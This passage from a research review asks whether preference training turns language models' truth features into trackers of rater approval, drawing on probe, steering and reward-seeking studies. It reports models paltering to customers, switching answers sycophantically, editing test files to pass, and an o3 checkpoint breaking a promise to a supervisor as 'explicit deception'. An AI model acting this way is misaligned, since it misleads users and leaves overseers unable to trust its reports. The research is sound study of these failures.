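The belief question is also a prompt, and RLHF may have changed how the model responds to it. A model that has learned to praise products might answer "yes" more often even if its truth feature has not changed. Or a feature might track approval in conversations with customers but track the facts in a two-option quiz. The quiz also has no option for "not specified", although some of the lists don't mention the product feature in question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

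The index is also hard to interpret when beliefs barely vary. In the analysis of a second set of scenarios, every scenario told the model about a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and the "claim" was whether its reply disclosed the drawback. The correct belief was therefore the same each time. If the models mostly held it, there was little variation in belief for their claims to correlate with. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, but these scores may not mean that the models were almost completely indifferent to truth.

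Who or what rated the replies during training also matters. The RLHF models come from an earlier study by the same team, and *Machine Bullshit* identifies the rater only as an "evaluator", who gave the top score to more than 80 percent of replies after training. If the evaluator saw only the prices, as the customer did, it could not have marked down false claims about the features, and the ratings would have rewarded good news whether or not it was true.

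Some of the misleading replies contained no false statement. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. After RLHF, the model recommended one whose filter type was not specified, called it the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and bagless design. The researchers call this paltering, or using literally true statements to mislead. They estimated how much each tactic reduced the benefit customers got from their choices, and the estimate for paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89. An accurate truth probe would classify most sentences in such a reply as true, so a model can win approval by misleading people even when its truth feature is accurate.

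### How well truth directions carry over from base models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for truth features directly in the activations of three models: the base model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it that had only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Instruct version, which had been through all the stages of post-training. For each model, the paper subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting truth directions were very similar in all three.

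They then trained a probe on the base model and applied it, unchanged, to the other two. On statements about cities, the base model's probe classified 95.9 percent of the Instruct model's activations correctly, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe trained on the Instruct model. Across six sets of statements, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the Instruct model's own probe to 3.8 points more accurate.

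The base model's truth direction could also control the post-trained Instruct model's true-or-false answers. The researchers added the direction to the Instruct model's activations to turn "FALSE" answers into "TRUE" ones and subtracted it to do the reverse. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

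The same kind of test did find a large change in how models refuse harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the Instruct model's own refusal direction, its refusal rate fell from 98 to 1 percent. Removing the base model's refusal direction instead lowered it only to 95 percent. The method can therefore detect changes made by post-training, so the similarity of the truth directions isn't just the result of an insensitive test.

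Post-training changed one aspect of how the models represent facts. The researchers copied activations from one model into another and checked whether the second model could use them to judge a statement. Copying from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training thus seems to have added representations that the base model can't use.

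The similarity of the truth directions before and after post-training is strong evidence against the old truth feature having been entirely replaced, but it can't rule out that the same feature now tracks rater approval. The test statements were simple and unambiguous, so they are unlikely to have included any where truth and rater approval differ.

### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models on answers in which truth and the user's approval could differ. They asked a model multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with an introduction from a user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who believed a particular option was correct. An example was sycophantic if the user suggested a different option and the model switched to it, and honest if the user suggested the model's original answer and the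 model kept it.

The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, excluding moral ones, and tested whether the probes could separate honest answers from sycophantic ones. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but fell to 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. If the probe scores for each type of answer follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between the average honest and sycophantic scores shrank from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.4 in the 70B model and 0.3 in the 8B model.

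The model agrees with the user in both kinds of example, so a feature that tracked the user's approval would be equally high on both and score 0.5. The truth feature scores closer to 0.5 in the chat models than in the base models, as we would expect if post-training had partly turned it into a tracker of user approval.

The probes' scores could also have fallen without the features changing function, if chat models give more weight to a professor's opinion as evidence. Consistent with this, the 70B chat model switched its answer in only 8.5 percent of cases, and less often when it had been confident. But the probes did about as badly when the researchers kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

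Another possible explanation is how the researchers made the comparison. They trained a new probe for each model, and a probe can combine several directions, some of which separate true from false in many domains and others in only one. If post-training changed which directions best separate ordinary statements, the new probe could leave out a direction that still marks sycophantic answers as false. The information was still present in the 70B chat model, where a probe trained on the sycophancy examples themselves separated them almost perfectly, and a single probe trained on all the domains together also did well. This is compatible with rerouting, since the model could keep track of which answer is true while something else determines what it says.

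Ying and colleagues describe the effect of post-training as a change in geometry, meaning a change in how the directions lie relative to one another. They measure the similarity of two probe directions, *a* and *b*, as

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' readings on those data. Across pairs of domains, it predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one would work on the other (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the directions). The similarity between the probes for ordinary truths and the probes for sycophancy was lower in the chat models than in the base models.

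A lower correlation means that the two probes now pick up different things, but it doesn't show why. The correlation would fall if the old truth feature had started to track approval. It would also fall if post-training had given the model a separate signal for going along with the user and the sycophancy probe was detecting that signal.

### Truth against the user's expectations

In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labeled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe that tracks truth would rank the statements in the opposite order from these labels and score near 0, while a probe that tracks what the user expects would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored close to 0.5, so they seem to have followed neither consistently. A probe trained on the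 dishonest-person examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it tended to rank true statements below false ones.

These results suggest that an instruction to be dishonest can disrupt the readings of an ordinary truth probe. They provide little evidence about preference training, because an expectation created by one prompt differs from the approval of the people or models that rated answers in training. The researchers also compared base and chat models only on sycophancy.

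Pushing activations along these directions had small effects. In Llama 8B, across 1,024 factual questions, directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the most general direction lowered them by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered them even more, which suggests that the model doesn't recall facts using the direction that best separates honest from sycophantic answers. Since the test compared directions within a single model, it can't show whether post-training caused this division.

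### Directions for giving way to users

If sycophancy comes from rerouting, researchers should be able to change how often a model gives way to users without changing how it tells true from false. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues tried this with two small post-trained models in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA and challenged each answer, as in the "Are you sure?" test. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7 percent.

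Probes could tell with up to 99.6 percent accuracy whether Gemma was giving way. The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction the probes associated with standing firm. This worked best in a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell to 34.4 percent for Gemma and 25.0 percent for Llama. As a control, the researchers shifted the heads in random directions, which gave 45.1 percent for Gemma and 42.7 percent for Llama. About a third of Llama's improvement may therefore have come simply from disturbing the activations.

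In Gemma, they compared this sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction of a kind that earlier researchers had used to make answers more accurate. Shifting the activations along the truthful direction improved the model's answers both before and after the user's challenge, but the model abandoned correct answers about as often as before. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.22, whereas it would be close to −1 if sycophancy were simply the opposite of truthfulness.

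The sycophancy heads drew most on the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's apology. This is roughly what we would expect if the user's view enters the answer through a separate term, as in the earlier formula *p* = σ(*w* · *f* + *v* · *a* + *c*). Reducing the user's influence, *v*, would then make the model defer to the user less often without changing the truth feature's reading, *f*.

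Genadi and colleagues also found that a direction can predict sycophancy very well without being a useful way to control it. A probe in Gemma's MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately, detected sycophancy with 97.3 percent accuracy. Yet when the researchers shifted the activations there, the model gave in slightly more often than with no intervention.

Models can also give way on matters of opinion, where there may be no truth to track. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this with giving way on facts. In the factual conversations, the model first corrects a user's false claim, and in the others it first declines to take sides on the user's opinion. The user then pushes back. The researchers trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on both:

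| Model | Trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions seem to share a direction. The directions Baez and colleagues used to steer them had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each one also affected the other kind of sycophancy. A direction that works equally well for facts and opinions probably represents something like going along with the user rather than the truth of a claim. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11 and the directions transferred much less well, so its factual sycophancy might depend more on how it represents truth.

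The probes read the activations at the end of each reply, after the model had given in to the user or kept its position. They may therefore detect the wording of agreement as well as its cause, although the researchers tried to control for differences in topic, length and the user's phrasing.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied how sycophancy develops in the reasoning that models write before answering. Duszenko gave four small reasoning models science questions that they usually got right when nobody suggested an answer. The user first talked about a personal difficulty or uncertainty, then suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before it and 20 from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points.

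In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. At first the model favoured the right answer by about 220 to 1. After it wrote a sentence about the tsunami in its reasoning, it favoured the user's answer by 11 to 1. Across the four models, probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

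Duszenko found that sycophancy built up gradually during the reasoning, so a truth probe might give different results at different points. Early on, the suggested answer might read as false, as rerouting predicts. By the end, it might read as true, and that reading might help produce the final answer. This alone would not show that the feature had acquired a new function, because bad reasoning can also cause a feature that tracks truth to give a wrong reading. The study measured answer probabilities, not truth features, so it doesn't show whether the readings changed this way.

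All three studies examined models after training. They give some evidence that sycophancy and truth have partly separate representations, but the separation may have existed before anyone rated the models' answers.

### How a prompt can shift a truth direction

A model's truth direction can change with the prompt even when its weights stay the same. Poulis and colleagues gave models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts like this one, the truth direction they found with the question was almost at right angles to the one they found without it. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions, so the direction depended on whether the prompt asked for a judgement, not on its exact wording.

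In some layers, probes trained on the bare statements also became much less accurate when the question came first. To check that punctuation was not the cause, the researchers ended both prompts with a full stop. The results were similar in the layers where truth directions form.

This complicates any comparison of base and chat models. A chat model has learned to treat a user's message as a request, whereas a base model may treat it as part of a document to continue. The same prompt could therefore lead only one of them to evaluate a statement, and that alone would make their truth directions differ. The prompts may also help explain why Du and colleagues found so little change. They gave every model four example statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", which probably led all of them to judge the next statement. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, used ordinary questions and answers.

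### Training stages and widely believed facts

Most of these comparisons also can't isolate preference training, because chat models have usually had supervised fine-tuning as well, which could also have changed their truth features. Du and colleagues included a model with only supervised fine-tuning, but it was trained on a public collection of data rather than the data Meta used for its Instruct model, so the difference between the two models doesn't measure the effect of preference training. The shop experiment comes closer because it compared models before and after RLHF, but it used the models' answers to measure belief.

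Some base models have already been trained on instruction data. Qwen 2.5's developers included it in pretraining, while Gemma 2's developers kept pretraining and instruction tuning separate (Xu, 2026, *From Geometry to Behavior*). Xu looked for the direction that leads a model to explain things by analogy, and compared it between base and instruction-tuned versions. The cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma. This may be relevant to a weaker result in the sycophancy study. Ying and colleagues found that post-training separated sycophancy from ordinary truth in the Qwen models only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights. If a base model has already seen examples of helpful replies, comparing it with its chat version will understate the effect of training on such replies.

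Xu also found that the analogy direction existed in Gemma's base models but had little effect on their output until after instruction tuning. So post-training can increase an existing direction's effect on a model's behaviour. But the truth direction could already switch the Llama base model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

The choice of statements is the most serious problem for testing whether truth features have come to track rater approval. When Ying and colleagues used a language model to write true statements about the world, they asked it for "basic, widely-known facts" that were simple and uncontroversial. Such statements reduce labeling errors, but they also make truth coincide with what raters believe.

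To see why this matters, let *T* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *B* be 1 if raters believe it and −1 if they reject it. Suppose that a feature's reading is

reading = *t* · *T* + *b* · *B*

where *t* and *b* are the weights the feature gives to truth and to rater belief. For widely known facts and obvious falsehoods, *T* and *B* are equal, so the reading depends only on the sum *t* + *b*. If preference training changed the weights from *t* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 to *t* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, these statements would not reveal it:

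| Statement | True? | Raters believe it? | Before training or after rerouting | After re-functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon | Yes | No | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon | No | Yes | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A study that used only the first and last rows would find a perfectly preserved truth feature in either case.

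### An experiment to separate truth from rater belief

None of these studies used all four kinds of statement to compare a model before and after preference training alone. To do so, researchers would first ask the intended raters which statements they believe, then collect equal numbers of statements for each row of the table, matched for subject, length and the use of words such as "not". Questions based on common misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, could supply many of the false statements that raters believe. True statements that most raters reject may be harder to find, especially since the model must also have learned that they are true.

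The researchers would start with a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning but has not had preference training. They would train a truth probe on it using the balanced statements, so that information about raters' beliefs would not help the probe identify the true ones. They would then train two copies of the model on ratings that differ only in the discriminating cases, where one set favours the raters' misconceptions and the other favours the truth.

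They would leave half of the misconceptions out of the ratings and use them only for testing. After training, they would apply the original probe to both copies with identical prompts, and also train a new probe on each copy. The possible results would have different explanations:

| Result in the copy rated by people with misconceptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Its answers follow the raters, but its truth readings don't change | Rerouting |
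| Its readings change only for misconceptions that appeared in the ratings | The model has learned particular errors |
| Its readings also move towards the raters' views on misconceptions left out of the ratings | Re-functioning |
| The original probe fails, but a new one still separates true from false | The information has moved to another direction |

The copy trained on accurate ratings would control for side effects of training, such as those caused by a new answering style.

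The researchers would also need to shift the activations along the truth direction before and after preference training to confirm that the feature affects the model's answers.

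## Whether models come to represent approval itself

A model rewarded for raters' approval needs some way to predict that approval, but it doesn't have to use its truth feature. It could have a second feature that is high when a rater would like an answer and low otherwise. The truth feature could then keep tracking truth while the approval feature determined what the model said, which would be a form of rerouting.

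The earlier formula for a single statement shows what difference this would make. Let *g* be the approval feature's reading, 1 if the rater would approve of affirming the statement and −1 if the rater would prefer a denial. Let *u* be the strength of its connection to the answer. The model affirms the statement with probability

*p* = σ(*w* · *f* + *u* · *g* + *c*)

Training changes *u* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) · *g* · *d*, where *d* is again the reward for affirming minus the reward for denying. If the approval feature is accurate, *g* and *d* always have the same sign, so training strengthens its connection on every question. Training strengthens an accurate truth feature's connection only where truth and approval agree, and weakens it in discriminating cases.

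Suppose the truth feature correctly classifies the Great Wall sentence as false (*f* = −1), with *w* = 2 and *c* = 0, and the raters believe the myth. The model affirms the sentence 12 percent of the time when *u* is 0 and 98 percent of the time when *u* is 6. The pressure to change the truth feature's value is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.105 to 0.018 between these two cases. Once the approval feature reliably produces the approved answer, changing the truth feature to track approval would add little reward.

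On the way there, however, *p*(1 − *p*) rises to its maximum of 0.25, when the model is evenly split. The longer the model spends near that point, the more the ratings push on the truth feature. This period should be shorter if the model can already predict approval when preference training begins, because training then only has to connect an existing feature to the answer. A base model may well have such a feature, since web text is full of reviews, exam marks and replies to other people's comments, and predicting it well requires some knowledge of what people like.

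### Reading feedback from internal activity

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find feedback signals inside fine-tuned models. They trained small models, most with under 200 million parameters, on three tasks. The first used reinforcement learning to reward positive words in film-review text, using a list of words that people had scored from −4 to +4. The other two used DPO, one on the HH-RLHF comparisons and the other on pairs in which the preferred answer was the more toxic one.

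The researchers then took the five layers that training had changed most, passed their activations through sparse autoencoders and trained probes to predict what feedback a text would have received. For the DPO models, the probes distinguished text that would earn positive feedback from text that would earn negative feedback with at least 99.8 percent accuracy. They were much worse at predicting the scores of individual words. The rank correlation between their scores and the list's was only 0.02 to 0.09, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. The predicted scores usually had the right sign, but one probe scored "precious" at −0.81, compared with 2.7 on the list.

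The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence for an approval feature than they look. A language model had written more harmful and less harmful versions of each test text, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing harmful text from harmless text. For the models trained to be toxic, Marks and colleagues swapped the positive and negative labels, and the probes did equally well. Probes that detect toxicity would be expected to do so, since the labels determine which end of the scale counts as approval. A base model can presumably distinguish toxic text from polite text too, and the main experiments included no probe on the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show that the feedback created the signal.

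The film-review task has the same difficulty. Marks and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify features related to positive or negative sentiment, then set those features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and didn't change in the third. Two of the models therefore seem to have used these features. But a feature for positive words doesn't represent approval itself, even if positive words always earned approval in training.

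Better human comparisons don't remove this ambiguity. Kirin, who also tried to read human preferences from a model's internal states, used HH-RLHF pairs in which length was a poor predictor of which response people preferred. A probe that does well on these pairs can't be relying on length alone, but it could still be detecting helpfulness, politeness or harm. To isolate approval, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the rater approves of.

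### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained to seek approval. They taught it about reward models' biases through invented documents and trained it to do whatever it believed reward models favour. The model also acted on biases it had read about but never been rewarded for following.

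Separate habits, each learned from its own reward, couldn't produce this spread to unrewarded biases. The model must have combined what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to act on such information. A feature for approval would make this easy, since new information about what reward models score highly could change the feature's activation, and therefore the model's answers, without further reward.

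But the researchers installed the objective on purpose. Their model shows that a language model can pursue approval in general, not that ordinary preference training leads to this.

### How contrastive belief training works

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether models had acquired such a tendency by themselves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

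Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the study, gives an example of each without the other in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could fake its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended. Truthful answers could likewise come from a model that seeks only approval.

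The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. But a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs by further training, in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style. They also described a second world with the two preferences reversed.
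2. A language model turned each description into thousands of articles, memos and other documents. These stated what the authorities preferred but never showed an AI system complying, so that a model couldn't simply imitate the behaviour.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the documents from the first world and another copy on those from the second.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

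If *f* is one style and ¬*f* its opposite, the measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers ¬*f*) − R(G prefers ¬*f*, D prefers *f*)

G is the grader, D is the other authority, and R is the share of outputs in style *f* from the copy that learned those preferences. The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader, −1 for one that always followed the other authority, and 0 for one that was influenced by neither, whichever style it used more often.

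The second authority is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership supported EU law and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes might also infer that users like the same thing. Teaching it that users want the opposite rules out that inference as an explanation for its behavior.

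### Checking the method on models with known goals

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour when its documents set the grader against users.

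The results were less clear for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader and away from users on three other coding tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader before they trained it to please anyone, and that the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means the size of a single model's gap is hard to interpret. Comparing the gap across versions of the same model is more informative, especially because one authority's documents might be more convincing than another's.

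Two models from another organization, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned something more general than a few specific ways to cheat.

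### How the grader's influence grew during an o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run in the development of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The style choices had no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite worlds.

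Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over all three rivals grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little, but they should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general. The grader's advantage clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but the results were mixed on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely.

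The comparison with users is relevant to sycophancy because it is often unclear whether a sycophantic model is pleasing the user or whatever rated its answers in training. These checkpoints increasingly followed the grader even when they had learned that users wanted the opposite.

The researchers then replaced the style choice with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one world the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The shares of cases in which the model broke its promise were as follows:

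| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly in a second test, where a model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

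The documents that praised finishing the task had little effect on the late checkpoint, which already broke the promise nearly as often before reading any documents. Those in which the grader rewarded honesty removed most of the dishonesty. By default, then, the checkpoint behaved much as if it assumed that the grader cared only about the task. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

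A model can break a promise without being mistaken about the facts. In one transcript, the late checkpoint described its plan in its written reasoning as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then carried it out. If that reasoning reflects what the model represented, the model classified its own conduct correctly while the grader's preference determined what it did, as in rerouting. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

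### What the o3 results leave open

The o3 evidence comes from a single run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not a person or a model of people's preferences. The style tests show sensitivity to what a grader likes, but a preference for double quotation marks can't be factually wrong, so they don't show whether models are also sensitive to a rater's false beliefs. A model could be highly sensitive to code graders and still correct a rater who is wrong about the Great Wall.

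The method also measures only behaviour. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking partly by what a model represents, but a larger gap doesn't show where the representation is, or whether there is only one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) also distinguishes behaviour from internal mechanism. It describes a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours actions expected to earn high reward. The paper uses this description to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, and doesn't claim that any mechanism inside the model is structured like a motivation or a belief.

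A reasoning model might not need a lasting approval feature, because it could work out what the grader will reward in its written reasoning each time. This can't explain everything two o3 checkpoints did in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

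### Signs of the grader inside Claude models

The most direct evidence of an internal representation comes from two 2026 Anthropic system cards, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

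Linear probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish training tasks whose grading was easy to exploit from those whose grading was harder to exploit. The difference grew over training, as did the model's unverbalized reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers shifted activations away from the direction associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. These representations therefore appear to meet Harding's condition that a system must use the information it carries. Representations must also be capable of error, and these are, because a model can represent a grader as present when there is none.

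According to the system card, however, suppressing awareness of the grader mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. It did not greatly increase misaligned behaviour.

Knowing that there is a grader is also different from predicting which answer it will approve. In the formula, *g* has to be positive for an answer the grader would like and negative for one it wouldn't, but awareness of being graded could be the same for both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, similarly describes Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

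Detecting a grader could still affect how a model uses its other features. For example, an approval feature might influence the model's answers more during training than in conversations where the model detects no sign of grading. The model could then affirm a popular myth during training and correct it in those conversations, with no change in the truth feature's reading.

### When training favours reward-seeking

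A model can earn high reward without reasoning about reward, by learning a separate good habit for each kind of task. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favor reasoning about reward over such habits. It proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominant by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

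A simplified calculation shows why diversity could have this effect. Suppose a model has one habit for each type of task and also a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Both earn full reward wherever they apply, but the general strategy starts out 1,000 times less likely than each habit. Each unit of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works on the current task by *e* (about 2.7). The model receives ten units of training, divided equally among the types of task.

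| Types of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy compared with a habit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026-fold | 22,026-fold | 1,000 times less likely |
| 2 | 148-fold | 22,026-fold | 7 times less likely |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 22,026-fold | 8 times more likely |

The amount of training is the same in every row. With more types of task, each habit gets a smaller share of the training, while the general strategy benefits from all of it. The calculation leaves out two things that would slow reward-seeking. Training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, and a model may guess wrongly about what the grader wants.

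A team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research has since published Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general mathematical account of why traits become more common during reinforcement learning (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments about those pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models.

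*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training favours reward-seeking. If so, this complicates the earlier argument, based on Dretske's work, that varied feedback favours truth because truth is much of what different raters have in common. Different training tasks also have a grader in common. Tracking truth and seeking reward are both general strategies, so variety should favour both over narrow habits. Training favours reward-seeking over tracking truth only in cases where the truth and the rewarded answer differ, and only if the model can predict what each grader will accept. If a model were trained with many graders that rarely made predictable mistakes, training would do little to favour reward-seeking over tracking truth.

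The growth of reward-seeking in the o3 run may also not be typical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model can also come from documents that fail to instil the beliefs properly. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.
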